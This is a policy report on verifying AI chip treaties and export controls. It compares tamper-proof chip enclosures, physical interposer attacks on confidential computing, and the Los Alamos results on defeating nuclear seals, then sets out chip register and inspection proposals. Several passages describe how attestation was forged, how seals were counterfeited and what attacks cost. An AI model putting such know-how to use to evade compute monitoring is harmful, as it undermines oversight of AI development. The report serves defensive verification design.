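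A buyer in late 2026 needs to check certification dates. According to NIST's *Certificate #4558*, the IBM 4770's approval under the older FIPS 140-2 standard ends on 21 September 2026. NIST moved an earlier IBM card's certificate to a historical list when it expired, but that doesn't mean anyone had broken the card. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* shows a successor to Private Machines' R1 in the queue for the newer FIPS 140-3 in September 2025.

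Nobody has publicly broken the current devices. This is encouraging but weaker evidence of security than it sounds, because IBM and Private Machines publish little about how their defences work. An older IBM device, the 4758, was broken even though its hardware had a level 4 certificate. In 2001 two Cambridge researchers, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton, got keys out of it through a weakness in the commands its software accepted, without any physical intrusion that the mesh could detect.

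Level 4 certification also has two limits for AI chips. The standard is designed to protect secrets, so a bank's key module has done its job once its keys are gone, but an AI chip may still work very well without its keys. And export officials can't learn from a certificate whether a state would have to spend $1,000 or $1 million to break each device.

### Putting a 1,200-watt chip in a sealed box

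A sealed box is good at keeping people out, but it also traps heat. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, as much as a small electric heater, and a server with eight of them must remove almost 10 kilowatts of heat. By comparison, the slot for a plug-in card supplies at most 75 watts.

The enclosure wall can go between the chip and the metal plate that cools it, but it then has to be extremely thin and conduct heat very well, which leaves little room for a mesh. Otherwise, the enclosure can surround both the chip and its cooler, and the heat has to leave some other way. Air cooling requires holes in the wall. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling them with metal foam that lets air through but leaves no straight path for a tool, and using radio to check that the foam hasn't changed. Liquid cooling, which Nvidia's densest racks require, normally needs pipes through the wall. A closed loop of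 liquid inside the enclosure could instead pass its heat to a second loop outside, so that no liquid crosses the boundary. This is probably the cleanest solution, but the heat exchanger takes up space and makes the chip run a little hotter.

Repairs may be even more of a nuisance. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100 chips, it had 466 interruptions in 54 days, almost nine a day, and attributed 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Technicians normally open the server and replace a part. If opening it destroys the chips, fixing a failed fan or a loose cable can do as much damage as a break-in. The enclosure could hold spare chips, so that the system keeps working after a few failures. This is easier if the enclosure surrounds a whole server or rack, but an attacker who defeats it then gets everything inside.

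The cost of false triggers depends on how often they happen. Suppose the sensors on one chip go off by mistake once in a hundred years on average. A cluster of 16,000 chips would then have 160 false triggers a year, or about three a week. If each one permanently destroyed a chip, the losses would be $4.8 million a year, assuming $30,000 per chip, and training would also be interrupted. At one false trigger per chip every thousand years, the chip losses would fall to $480,000 a year, which a large company might accept. But a designer can't easily show that a sensor is that reliable before thousands of them have run for years in hot, vibrating racks. Making the sensors less sensitive would reduce false triggers, but the sensors would miss more real intrusions.

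A milder response would do less damage when triggered by mistake. The chip could erase its keys and be sent back to the factory for new ones. But the factory would then have to tell a false alarm from a clever intrusion, which amounts to an inspection.

These protections can't raise the chip's price by more than buyers will accept. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that buyers would tolerate an increase of 1% to 2% in ordinary conditions, 5% if a regulation required the protections, and perhaps 20% with strong political support. For a $30,000 chip, a 5% increase would allow $1,500 in total for the enclosure, sensors, battery and assembly.

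Protected chips would also take years to matter. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take 1 to 4 years to get changes into all the leading designs. Using an Epoch AI estimate, they add another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the previous generation to stop being useful for frontier work, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years after manufacturers start. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* adds that much of the research on tamper protection concerned smart cards and other low-power devices, and that nobody has tested the existing methods extensively on high-performance AI chips.

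### Cheap attacks on confidential computing

Today's servers have confidential computing, a set of features that lets a customer rent a machine without trusting the company that runs it. The processor encrypts the customer's data in memory and signs an attestation, a report on the software it has loaded. Petrie and Aarne think auditors could use these features fairly soon to check how a company has used its AI chips. But the features don't cover physical attacks, and in 2025 and 2026 several research teams showed that such attacks can be cheap.

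The attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a server's main processor and its memory. Two attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, appeared in autumn 2025 and worked on servers with an older type of memory. Their interposers cost between $50 and $1,000, according to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025). The Hacker News (2025) reported that Battering RAM, which used the $50 interposer, gave access to protected memory on both Intel and AMD systems.

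In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) attacked servers with current-generation memory. They spent less than $1,000 on equipment for the attack, using mostly second-hand parts, whereas earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. They extracted an Intel attestation key from a machine that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date. With that key they could sign false reports for any processor. They could also pass Nvidia's attestation with a report from a different computer while running their own work on an AI chip without protection. A company under a treaty could use this method to report one training run and carry out another.

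In *DDRop* (September 2026), De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues brought the cost of parts down to $159 per device, not counting research and assembly. Their board is small, works at the memory's full speed and takes minutes to install. It let them interfere with protected virtual machines on Intel and AMD systems. On Intel systems, they could also make a machine running any software they liked pass as an approved one.

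Intel and AMD have not treated these attacks as faults they need to fix. AMD replied to TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigation because physical attacks were out of scope. Intel took the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). After Battering RAM, Intel had pointed to a feature on some of its processors that can add protection and had urged customers to guard their machines, according to SecurityWeek. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no update could change how its current processors encrypt memory, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) likewise concludes that fixing the flaw behind TEE.fail and Battering RAM requires new hardware. An older Intel design for personal computers resisted this kind of attack but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. Intel gave up some security so that the server version could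 protect up to a terabyte.

The companies' position is reasonable for their normal customers. Confidential computing assumes a data centre with locks and guards, and after TEE.fail some users started checking that their hardware was in one. That assumption fails for a smuggled chip, because the attacker controls the locks and guards.

These results shouldn't count against secure enclosures, because none of the teams had to get through one. A good mesh around the processor and its memory would have made it much harder to install a board in minutes. The attacks also targeted the server's main processor, not the AI chip beside it, so they would not by themselves remove a licence check inside the AI chip. They are better evidence that cost estimates can be unreliable, since the $170,000 figure was off by a factor of more than a hundred.

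An enclosure would not have stopped every attack of 2026 either. *Mior* (2026), also published in September, describes another way to forge attestations on AMD servers, using only software. Manufacturers can correct some software flaws with an update, but a smuggler has good reason not to install it.

### Finding an attack and repeating it

For export controls, the cost of a successful attack on the ten-thousandth chip matters more than the cost of the first, which may be very high. Petrie and Aarne note that a data thief may need to break only one device, while someone who wants to escape a licence may have to modify thousands or even millions. Whether that is practical depends on the success rate, the equipment available, and the time and money each chip takes.

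Suppose a smuggler has 10,000 AI chips worth $30,000 each, in 1,250 servers of eight. Let F be the cost of finding the attack, N the number of chips, c the cost of treating each chip, f the share that the work ruins and V the value of a chip. Then

cost per working chip = (F + N × (c + f × V)) / (N × (1 − f)).

The figures below are invented, with F at $20 million throughout. Only the second row starts from a real figure, the $159 in parts from DDRop. Adding some labour brings this to about $400 per server, or $50 per chip, assuming a similar device could defeat the chip's protection.

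| What each chip needs | Cost per chip treated | Chips ruined | Total cost | Cost per working chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A software change | $10 | none | $20.1 million | $2,010 |
| A small device in its server | $50 | none | $20.5 million | $2,050 |
| Laboratory work on its enclosure | $5,000 | 20% | $130 million | $16,250 |
| Laboratory work on a better enclosure | $20,000 | 50% | $370 million | $74,000 |

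In the first two rows, finding the attack accounts for nearly all of the cost. A smuggler with only 100 chips would have to spend about $200,000 per chip and would probably give up, but with 10,000 chips the attack adds about 7% to the price of each chip. If someone has already published the method, F is close to zero and defeating the device in the second row costs $50 per chip. Protection that makes an attack hard to find but easy to repeat is therefore weakest against the largest smugglers, whom export officials most want to stop.

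In the lower rows, the smuggler has to pay for the attack again on every chip. At $16,250 per chip, the attack is still worthwhile for a buyer who can't get chips legally. At $74,000, it is cheaper to buy chips without the enclosure at double the price, if any are available. The time the attack takes may matter more than the money. If one laboratory machine can treat one chip a day, ten machines need 1,000 days, or about 2.7 years, to treat all 10,000 chips. By then the chips are close to the end of their useful life at the frontier.

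A designer should therefore try to make each repetition of an attack slow and destructive. The designer can give every chip its own key and make the housing from materials that are difficult to work with on a production line. Paired components, which do not work with parts from another board, would also help. Work on this scale has a precedent in the assembly lines reported in November 2023, which took apart consumer graphics cards and rebuilt them for AI data centres. Those cards had no mesh to get through, but the reports suggest that an attacker could organise a few thousand careful modifications without much difficulty. The tools, including electron microscopes and focused ion beams, are also getting cheaper.

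Petrie and Aarne judge from the public literature that the best secure enclosures are very hard to get past, but that states can probably do it. They find it difficult to estimate how much each additional device would cost a state to break into. A state with ten times the smuggler's budget could easily afford to find an attack, so the protection depends almost entirely on c and f. Nobody has published good figures for either. A manufacturer could get some by paying an independent laboratory to break into thirty identical enclosures and record the time, cost and losses for the last ten.

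## How nuclear inspectors use seals, and how the seals did in tests

There is a published test of that kind for seals, but not yet for secure enclosures. Inspectors fix a seal to a container so that they can tell later whether anyone has opened it. Between 1995 and 2006, a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, published results for a total of 244 kinds of seal. The team beat every one, including 46 that were in use in nuclear programmes somewhere in the world. The IAEA still relies on seals and checked 26,000 of them in 2023.

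### Measuring once

The IAEA has to confirm that states are not taking nuclear material from civilian sites to make weapons. According to Nuclear Engineering International, its basic method is accounting. Inspectors measure the material themselves and compare the results with the state's records. But measuring takes time, and some material is hard to reach again. Spent reactor fuel in a dry storage cask, for example, sits behind thick shielding and a heavy lid. Reopening the cask to check the fuel would be expensive and would expose people to radiation.

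Inspectors check the fuel before the operator closes the cask, and then seal the lid. If the seal is intact a year later, they can still rely on the earlier check. The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge. The IAEA also seals its own monitoring instruments on a site, because the host could otherwise alter them.

A seal only lets inspectors keep relying on an earlier measurement. If the operator fooled them during that measurement, the result is still wrong even if the seal is intact. A broken seal doesn't prove theft either, since a forklift may have hit it by accident. Inspectors then have to measure the material again, if they still can.

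### From the copper cap to the electronic seal

The IAEA's traditional seal is a copper and brass capsule about the size of a coin. The agency adopted it in 1966 from a seal that the US tax service used. Each seal has a number and a unique pattern of random scratches on the inside, which inspectors record before they apply it. To fit the seal, the inspector loops a wire through the container's hasp, secures the ends inside the base and snaps on the cap, which should not come off without damage. At the next visit, the inspector checks the seal, removes it and fits a new one. Technicians at headquarters in Vienna then compare the scratches inside the old seal with the recorded image.

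To get into the container undetected, a host has to rejoin a cut wire invisibly, remove and restore the cap, or make a copy good enough to pass examination in Vienna. The inspector can't fully verify the seal until after the visit. Enders, Baird and colleagues (2021), in *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use*, an account by IAEA staff, give the need to check seals in the field as one reason to replace the design, which was over 50 years old. The design's age is also a weakness because potential cheats have had decades to study it.

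The replacement, the Field Verifiable Passive Seal, is also a loop seal. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the inspector takes three reference photographs when fitting it and compares them with new ones at the next visit. The comparison happens on site, so the seal doesn't have to go to Vienna. This is faster, but a handheld reader presumably can't examine a seal as thoroughly as a laboratory that takes it apart.

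Some passive seals use optical fibre instead of wire. The inspector loops a bundle of fibres through the hasp and brings the ends together in the seal's body. In the version the IAEA has used, a blade cuts some of the fibres at random as the seal closes. Light shining through the remaining fibres makes a pattern of dots that is different for every seal, and the inspector photographs it. If someone later cuts the bundle or substitutes another, a new photograph will differ from the first (Johnston 2006, *Tamper-Indicating Seals*).

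An electronic seal monitors its fibre continuously by sending pulses of light round the loop, and it records an opening if a pulse fails to return. The IAEA's older model, the Electronic Optical Sealing System, also stores the time of each opening and closing. The operator can therefore open a container for a legitimate reason, and inspectors can later compare the log with the operator's declarations and with camera footage. They can read the log on site or receive it remotely.

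Its successor, the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal, was in use at eight facilities in four states by mid-2025, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). "Asymmetric" refers to the private key the seal uses to sign its records. The agency finished designing a wireless version in 2024.

The IAEA is also trying to avoid sealing containers one by one. A laser curtain detects anyone who enters a storage area, and the agency had installed such systems at five facilities in four states by the end of 2024. Another laser system maps storage casks, and inspectors used it in Canada in 2024.

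### 275 inspectors

Seals save labour, and the IAEA has little to spare. In 2023 it carried out 3,136 field verifications, which took 14,302 days, and maintained 1,376 surveillance cameras. It also verified 26,000 seals that year, or about eight per field verification. In 2024, IAEA staff carried out more than 3,000 verifications at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

The IAEA has a core group of more than 275 inspectors. If they had done all of the 2023 work, each would have spent about 52 days in the field and accounted for about 95 seals. The group cannot grow quickly because new inspectors take a six-month introductory course, which only 11 people completed in the year to June 2025.

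Sweden's planned repository for spent fuel will require someone to seal a cask at one site, then check and remove the seal at another, roughly every day for decades. *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* reports that the IAEA currently lets an operator apply seals or remove them, but not both. Under that rule, inspectors would have to be present continuously at one of the two sites. If the operator did both jobs, the IAEA would not need inspectors there continuously, but it would need a seal it could trust even when the operator handled it from start to finish.

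### Missiles and warheads

Arms control treaties have relied more on identifiers than on seals. An identifier, or tag, shows which object an inspector is looking at, while a seal shows whether anyone has opened it. Johnston and Garcia point out in *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals* that in practice each needs some of the other's qualities. A tag is useless if the host can move it to another missile, and a seal without a unique mark is easy to swap for a new one.

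The START treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, required unique identifiers on mobile long-range missiles. American engineers had developed a tag for this, a patch of clear plastic full of tiny crystals that reflect light differently from every angle and are very hard to copy, but the two sides settled for serial numbers. New START, which took effect in 2011, extended the identifiers to all the long-range missiles and heavy bombers it covered. Inspectors could check them against the declared list on up to 18 visits a year.

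A serial number is easy to forge, but a state that painted the same number on two missiles would still have to hide one of them from satellites and from inspectors at other bases. The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

Inspectors have not yet followed individual warheads through dismantlement under any treaty, though several governments have practised it. In 2009, Norway and the United Kingdom held an exercise in which the Norwegians played a nuclear-armed state and the British played the inspectors, with a radioactive cobalt source in place of a weapon. France and Germany organised a similar exercise with a mock warhead in 2019 and repeated it in 2022. In these exercises, the inspectors try to keep track of an object they are not allowed to touch or see clearly.

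These limits affect the seals too. A host worried about espionage may not let foreigners handle its containers, so the host's own staff may have to fit the seals while the inspectors watch (Johnston and Maerli 2003, *International vs. Domestic Nuclear Safeguards*). A staff member can then leave the seal not quite closed, or palm it and fit a different one (Johnston, Warner and colleagues 2005, *Nuclear safeguards and security*).

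Inspectors can make it harder for the host to tamper with seals by choosing which of several seals the host fits, taking another away to examine, and keeping all the used parts. But few of the seals that Johnston (2001) reviewed in *Tamper-indicating seals for nuclear disarmament and hazardous waste management* seemed to be designed for disarmament.

### The Los Alamos tests

Roger Johnston, a physicist, led the Los Alamos team. The team considered a seal defeated only if an attacker opened it and then closed or replaced it without the inspector noticing, so just tearing it off didn't count.

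Johnston and Garcia, in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, describe attacks on seals by one well-practised person working alone, using tools and supplies that anyone can buy and sometimes a machine shop. One person could easily carry everything needed for any of the attacks, and for some it fitted in a trouser pocket. A few attacks took the manual skill of an average artist or craftsman. The team had access to a national laboratory's equipment, but Johnston wrote in 2006 that they had yet to see a seal that required a sophisticated attack, even among those in nuclear use.

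Counterfeiting a common wire-loop seal can be simple. The attacker notes the seal's serial number, gets seals of the same type (manufacturers often gave away free samples), removes the number from one and stamps on the noted number with a set of dies. The attacker then cuts the real seal off the container, takes the contents and attaches the copy. The team counted at least 105 ways to attack seals, including picking them open, building in a defect at the factory and bribing someone to alter the records.

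For the full sample of 244 designs, Johnston reported these results:

| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time at the container | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Tools and supplies for the first attack | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of each further seal of the same type | 62 cents | 5 cents |
| Time to devise the attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

A few slow or expensive attacks raise the means well above the medians. The times also exclude practice, which often took much longer than working out the method. Even so, at 43 seconds per seal, one trained person could defeat 10,000 seals in about 120 hours, which makes each of these attacks a class break.

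Paying more for a seal hardly helped. The most expensive seals cost about 10,000 times as much as the cheapest, but each extra dollar added only about 0.3 seconds to the attack time, and the correlation between price and attack time was weak, at about 0.1. Electronic seals were not much better than cheap mechanical ones. They had more parts to attack, and inspectors tended to believe the electronic reader even when the seal showed obvious damage.

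### Making the counts agree

The team's papers give several totals that appear to be one running count, so adding them together would probably count some designs more than once. *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals* (Johnston, Garcia and Grace, 1995) covered 79 designs. The next paper covered 94 designs and 132 demonstrated attacks, and describes itself as an extension of the first, so only 15 designs were new. The totals were 198 designs and 289 attacks by 2002, and 244 designs and 393 attacks by 2006. An abstract of *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) calls the 198 seals "additional", but adding them to the earlier 94 gives 292, more than the 244 reported four years later. Johnston and Garcia's conference paper also gives 198 as the number of designs they had defeated, without calling them additional.

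The reported attack times also changed. The 94-seal paper gives an average of 4.3 minutes and a maximum of just over two hours, while the 2006 article says that every design could be beaten within about 30 minutes. The team may have found quicker attacks, but it may also have measured time differently. The 94-seal paper counts the time to complete the attack, while the notes to Johnston's (2006) slides, *Vulnerability Assessments of Tamper-Indicating Seals*, count only the time spent at the container. The slides also give a median cost of nine cents for a repeat attack, compared with five in the article, but neither the difference in time nor the difference in cost matters much to a state.

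In 2005, Johnston and colleagues wrote that they had studied at least 20 seals then in nuclear use. A year later, Johnston put the number at 46, or 19% of the 244 seals. The two figures are compatible because the first was a minimum. The 46 were seals used for "nuclear safeguards", which here includes countries' protection of their own material, so not all of them were IAEA seals.

### How much the tests prove

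Whether an attack succeeds depends on how closely someone examines the seal afterwards. Johnston and Garcia sorted defeats into four types. A type 1 defeat gets past the usual inspection, type 2 also gets past an unusually careful look at the outside, and type 3 gets past an inspector who opens the seal and studies the inside. A type 4 defeat gets past the best forensic methods. They put about 15% of their 289 defeats in type 4 because they couldn't think of a technique that would reveal them.

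About 85% of the attacks could have been exposed by some kind of examination. This matters for a covert adversary, which has to worry about the most thorough examination the seal might get. A host that fools the inspector on site still can't be sure what the laboratory in Vienna will find. This uncertainty gives some protection to the metal cap seal and less to a seal that inspectors only photograph in the field. A host with a type 4 attack has little to fear with either seal.

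The tests also involved few real inspectors. Sponsors rarely paid for blind trials, in which inspectors must pick out the attacked seals without help, and usually accepted a demonstration instead. In one small trial at a conference on seals, 72 tamper-detection experts did no better than guessing at telling which food and medicine packages a student had opened. However, consumer packaging is much cheaper than a nuclear seal, and the experts had no laboratory.

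Trials can also make inspectors look better than they are, because inspectors in a trial know that some of the seals are fakes. In another experiment, which used copies of ancient clay seals, the volunteers called far too many of them counterfeit. An IAEA inspector has to avoid such false alarms, since each one means accusing a state.

Johnston reported that about 60% of the attacks had simple, cheap countermeasures and another 30% had more complicated ones. Most of the countermeasures involve changing how people use the seal. Inspectors can carry a genuine seal to compare with the one on the container, learn what the likeliest attacks look like, and keep used seals away from counterfeiters, who could reuse the parts. Johnston thought that a modest seal used carefully could do better than a sophisticated one used badly. However, security managers who heard about a simple fix often relaxed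 and never made it.

### When the adversary owns the building

Johnston and Maerli argue that these problems get worse under a treaty, because treaty monitoring reverses the usual security arrangement. A bank owns its vault and hires guards to keep burglars out, and a state guarding its own plutonium is in much the same position. But when the IAEA monitors a state, the state is the potential cheat, and it owns the material, the building and the fences and employs everyone who works there. The inspectors only visit, and are absent for most of the year.

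The host can spend months alone with a seal. For reasons of safety and secrecy, it can also insist on understanding and approving any equipment that inspectors bring in, so the inspectors can't rely on keeping the design secret. Employees who help their government cheat are loyal citizens following orders, so the inspectors can't expect them to inform on it. These employees face little personal danger, unlike a burglar, who risks prison, and the state may escape punishment by stalling or bargaining. The host can also use its country's engineers and spies. Johnston and Maerli estimate that a state can draw on a million to a billion times the resources of an individual or small group.

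They therefore object to the habit of reusing domestic security equipment for treaties. One of their examples was the IAEA's metal cap seal. US laboratory staff told them the agency had received a modified version, but they examined it and found only very minor changes.

The argument about access is stronger than the one about resources, at least for the seals of that time. The Los Alamos attacks needed only a patient person and a few dollars, so a state's far larger budget would not have made much difference. Its resources would begin to matter if seals became good enough to stop such attacks. The host's long, unsupervised access is a problem for any seal, however good.

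Treaty inspectors have some advantages over domestic security officers, such as a bank's guards. Their employer sends them to look for problems, whereas a domestic officer who reports one may embarrass the boss. They also don't have to intervene at the time, so they can examine the evidence slowly. But Johnston and Maerli point out that slow analysis further delays any response, when discovery may already come months late.

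### A secret that disappears

Johnston thought the main weakness of ordinary seals was in storing evidence of an intrusion until an inspector arrives. A seal may record the intrusion well, but the intruder can repair the damage, hide it or replace the seal with a copy before the inspection.

Johnston's remedy, "anti-evidence", is to store a secret in the seal when inspectors fit it. Only the inspectors know the secret, and the seal erases it as soon as it detects an opening. At the next visit, they check whether it is still there. An intruder has no evidence to repair or hide, because the sign of tampering is that the secret is missing. A perfect copy of the hardware doesn't help, since the intruder doesn't know what to store in it. A single guess has a 1 in 65,536 chance of being right if the secret is two bytes long, and a 1 in 4.3 billion chance if it is four bytes long.

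One prototype, the Time Trap, goes inside the container. Its parts cost less than $8. It holds a secret key and a formula that turns the key and the current time into a code. When someone opens the container, the seal displays the time and the code, then erases the key. In Johnston's simplified example, the key is 97,216. If someone opens the container at 10:30, the seal divides the key by 1,030 and drops the remainder, which gives 94. It then subtracts 26 until the result is 26 or less, which gives 16. The seal therefore displays 10:30 and P, the sixteenth letter.

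Suppose that was an intruder, and the inspector comes at 16:00. An untouched seal would show 16:00 and the letter H, because 97,216 divided by 1,600 gives 60, ignoring the remainder, and subtracting 26 twice leaves 8. The intruder can build a fake that shows 16:00, but can't work out the H without the key. One letter would be too easy to guess. The prototype had two, which gives 676 combinations. A serious version would need longer codes and a formula that nobody can reverse.

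With anti-evidence, inspectors also can't claim to have checked a seal they never looked at, because they have to report its code to headquarters. If the host's staff fit the seal, swapping it for another won't work, because the substitute won't produce the right code.

An anti-evidence seal works much like the tamper response that would erase a chip's keys, but a false alarm does much less damage. If a faulty sensor or a flat battery erases the seal's secret, the container and its contents are unharmed, and inspectors only have to check them again. Designers can therefore make the seal much more sensitive than a circuit that destroys a $30,000 chip.

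The method still depends on the sensor. If an intruder gets in without triggering it, the secret stays in place and the seal will indicate that the container is unopened. A host that can read the secret from the seal's memory, or get it from someone at headquarters, can also load it into a copy of the seal. Johnston's team demonstrated several working prototypes and thought them much more secure than ordinary seals. That assessment should be treated with caution because the team designed the prototypes itself, and Johnston and Garcia had warned that people who test their own security products tend to find few faults.

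### Cameras, accounts and newer seals

A state that defeats a seal still has to open the container, get the plutonium out of the building past the cameras, perhaps replace it with something that gives a similar radiation reading, and keep the accounts consistent. Inspectors might detect any of these steps. Johnston and Garcia acknowledge that users rarely rely on a seal alone, and that the combined weaknesses of several layers of security are extremely hard to analyse.

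Layers of protection help most when they fail independently. If a seal and a camera each miss 30% of intrusions, together they miss 9% when their failures are unrelated, but still 30% when the same trick defeats both. Shared failures are a real danger because the camera's housing also needs protection from tampering, a problem Johnston and Maerli called largely unsolved in 2003. To reduce this risk, the IAEA combines devices that work on different principles, and it recently approved such a dual system for a dry storage facility in Brazil.

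Accounting is the best backup for seals, but it works least well where seals are needed most. Inspectors can weigh a drum of uranium again after someone breaks its seal, but nobody will be able to measure a canister of spent fuel again once Sweden has buried it. Inspectors could count AI chips at any time, but, as with the buried canister, they couldn't go back and measure what a chip computed while its seal was open.

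Johnston and Warner gave the harshest assessment in 2010. In *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes*, they judged that many seal programmes, including nuclear ones, were largely theatre, giving the appearance of security without much of the substance. They listed 25 warning signs of theatre and thought 16 often applied to nuclear seals, though they admitted that others might score the list differently. They still saw some use in a weak programme, because it gets inspectors into nuclear facilities, where they can look around and talk to staff.

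The IAEA has since started to replace its main passive and electronic seals, so the Los Alamos figures don't cover the newest ones. Other designs are still in development, including a prototype from Sandia National Laboratories with small beads that turn brown if someone tampers with the container (Rappe, 2024, *Color-changing materials could safeguard nuclear material, other valuable substances*).

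There is little public evidence of how well the new seals resist attack. The IAEA requires a favourable vulnerability assessment before it deploys a seal, but it does not publish details that could help a host defeat one. It reports that its electronic seals, cameras and other monitoring systems were available more than 99.9% of the time in the year to June 2025. That shows that they seldom break down, but it does not measure how long a skilled attacker would need to defeat a seal.

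Johnston and Garcia suggested that testers publish a summary without the sensitive details. It would state who did the testing, whether they had a conflict of interest, how many attacks they tried, and how much time and money each attack took. Nobody could copy an attack from such a summary, and governments considering seals for a new treaty would learn roughly how good the current ones are.

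## How sealing and inspecting AI chips would work

Nobody seals and inspects AI chips under a treaty today, but three of the proposals for doing so give enough detail to follow a chip from the factory to its destruction. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Mauricio Baker works out how inspectors could keep account of AI chips, mostly with methods already used in nuclear treaties. Baker offers this to show that it could be done, and explicitly not as a recommendation. Aarne and Petrie assume purpose-built hardware, with a security processor beside each AI chip and a secure enclosure around both. They discuss the factories at length. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect most of the ideal hardware to be years away and argue that physical access can often substitute for it.

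All three call for a chip register. In Baker's version, a state would report each advanced AI chip's identifier, specifications and location to an international organisation and keep the entry up to date. It could keep chips only in factories, storage sites, data centres and destruction sites, or in transit for a limited time. A chip found anywhere else would be a violation in itself, so inspectors wouldn't have to prove tampering. Aarne and Petrie think a treaty could do without a register only if the enclosures were perfectly tamper-proof, the chips could always block forbidden work, and nobody worried about chips that lacked these features. They consider that very unlikely at the start.

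### From the factory to the rack

A seal can only reveal tampering that happens after it is applied, so the checks have to begin at the factory. Aarne and Petrie would have someone other than the manufacturer test every security processor. Examiners would also take perhaps one in 1,000 finished devices, feed it unexpected inputs, and try to break in to see whether its tamper response works. They would image some of these devices in detail to compare them with the approved design. The test results would be linked to each chip's identifier. If someone altered 1,000 devices before they were sealed, the chance of at least one being examined at that sampling rate is about 63%, and the examiner would still have to notice the alteration. Aarne and Petrie would also distribute finished devices among customers at random, so that a buyer could not arrange to receive an altered batch.

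Neither side will want to rely on a housing that the other designed. Aarne and Petrie suggest, as one option, that each bloc make the housings for the other bloc's chips. This seems well suited to tamper evidence, because the bloc that wants to detect tampering would make the seal. Aarne and Petrie don't think the same swap would work for the security processor, since a hidden flaw there might let one bloc restrict the other's chips.

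Next, the chip goes into the register. The entry needs the chip's identity, owner and location, plus a reference photograph or first measurement of the housing for later inspectors to compare it with. Scher and Thiergart think a register of owners and locations could be ready in under a year. Existing paperwork is a poor substitute because, as Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, US export records add up shipments over time and don't show what is at a site now. The exception is a group of foreign data centres with advance US approval, which must keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

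The obvious way to cheat a register is to keep a chip out of it. This is hard with new chips because fewer than 20 facilities make the most advanced ones. But Scher and Thiergart note that millions of AI chips already exist and that, to their knowledge, nobody has tracked them centrally. Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on chipmakers' records, after which owners would send some of the old chips back to have housings fitted. A seal fitted to a three-year-old chip can show only later tampering, and the owner may have copied the key long before.

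A site with 100,000 chips needs 100,000 seals if each chip has its own, but only about 1,400 if each seal encloses a 72-chip rack. However, technicians will need to get into a rack much more often than into a chip. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, even mention treating an entire data centre as the enclosure. They think nuclear-style seals and round-the-clock cameras would be fairly simple to adapt, and that although people have beaten some older seals, doing so undetected on a large fraction of a data centre's chips would be difficult. The Los Alamos results make this less reassuring. At a median of 43 seconds per seal, the host could get through the seals quickly, and most of its work would be tampering with the chips themselves.

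The sealed chip then travels to the data centre. Aarne and Petrie want tamper-evident packaging, and Baker would add cameras and GPS devices to the vehicles. The register records when the chip left and when it arrived. A host could claim that any chip it can't produce is in transit. To limit this, Baker adapts a rule from IAEA practice that sets a minimum holding period between receiving a chip and shipping it on, so that a storage site can't always claim the chip left that morning.

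At installation, inspectors compare the building with the host's declared drawings and look for rooms that aren't on them. They check each chip's housing against the register, record which rack the chip is in and put up cameras. Undeclared chips could still be mixed in with declared ones, so Baker would have inspectors count the chips in server rooms and check the identifiers of some of them. Baker would also post inspectors at the exits, because staff could carry undeclared chips out of a room just before the inspectors reach it.

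### The visit

Months later, inspectors arrive at short notice with a random list of identifiers that includes this chip's. The operator opens the rack. An inspector reads the label, compares the housing with the reference record, has the chip sign a challenge and reviews its log. The inspector then records the result in the register, along with anything the host has to explain.

A label is weak evidence that a server is genuine. Avellar and Grunewald describe the 2026 US indictment of three men connected with the server maker Super Micro, whom prosecutors accuse of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used non-working replicas of servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to replace machines that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend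 that inspectors get the names of the host's representatives in advance, test whether the equipment works and examine the stickers for tampering. They would use serial numbers as a quick screen and confirm the result with a cryptographic signature from a running chip, which a non-working replica can't produce.

Inspectors could do some of this by video. Because software can now generate a convincing fake feed, Avellar and Grunewald suggest having local staff carry a camera through the building while an auditor tells them where to go, which racks to open and what code to hold up. This may be good enough for finding a server, but it is much less suitable for checking a seal, since a picture that shows a rack label clearly may not show a carefully repaired cut.

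Avellar and Grunewald also propose having chips sent to the inspector. The owner of a randomly chosen chip would have 24 to 48 hours to ship it to a nearby embassy or similar office, and could borrow a spare in the meantime. They designed this for export controls, where meeting the short deadline shows that the chip was probably in the country. Under a treaty, it would also give an examiner better instruments and more time than an on-site inspection would. But the host would have a day or two alone with a chip it knows inspectors will examine, and could use that time to repair the housing or move the identifier to another chip. The method also doesn't work for a chip behind a rack-sized seal.

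### What each kind of evidence shows

An inspector needs to know whether the chip is the one in the register and whether anyone has opened it. Much of the available evidence addresses only one of these questions.

| Evidence | Was the chip opened? | Is it the same chip? | If the chip is dead | Readiness for AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible seal or patterned housing | Yes, unless the host restored it | Identifies only the housing | Still works | One to five years, by Scher and Thiergart's estimate |
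| PUF enclosure, measured again | Yes, if the damage exceeds normal drift | Identifies only the housing | Works if the measuring circuit does | Research designs |
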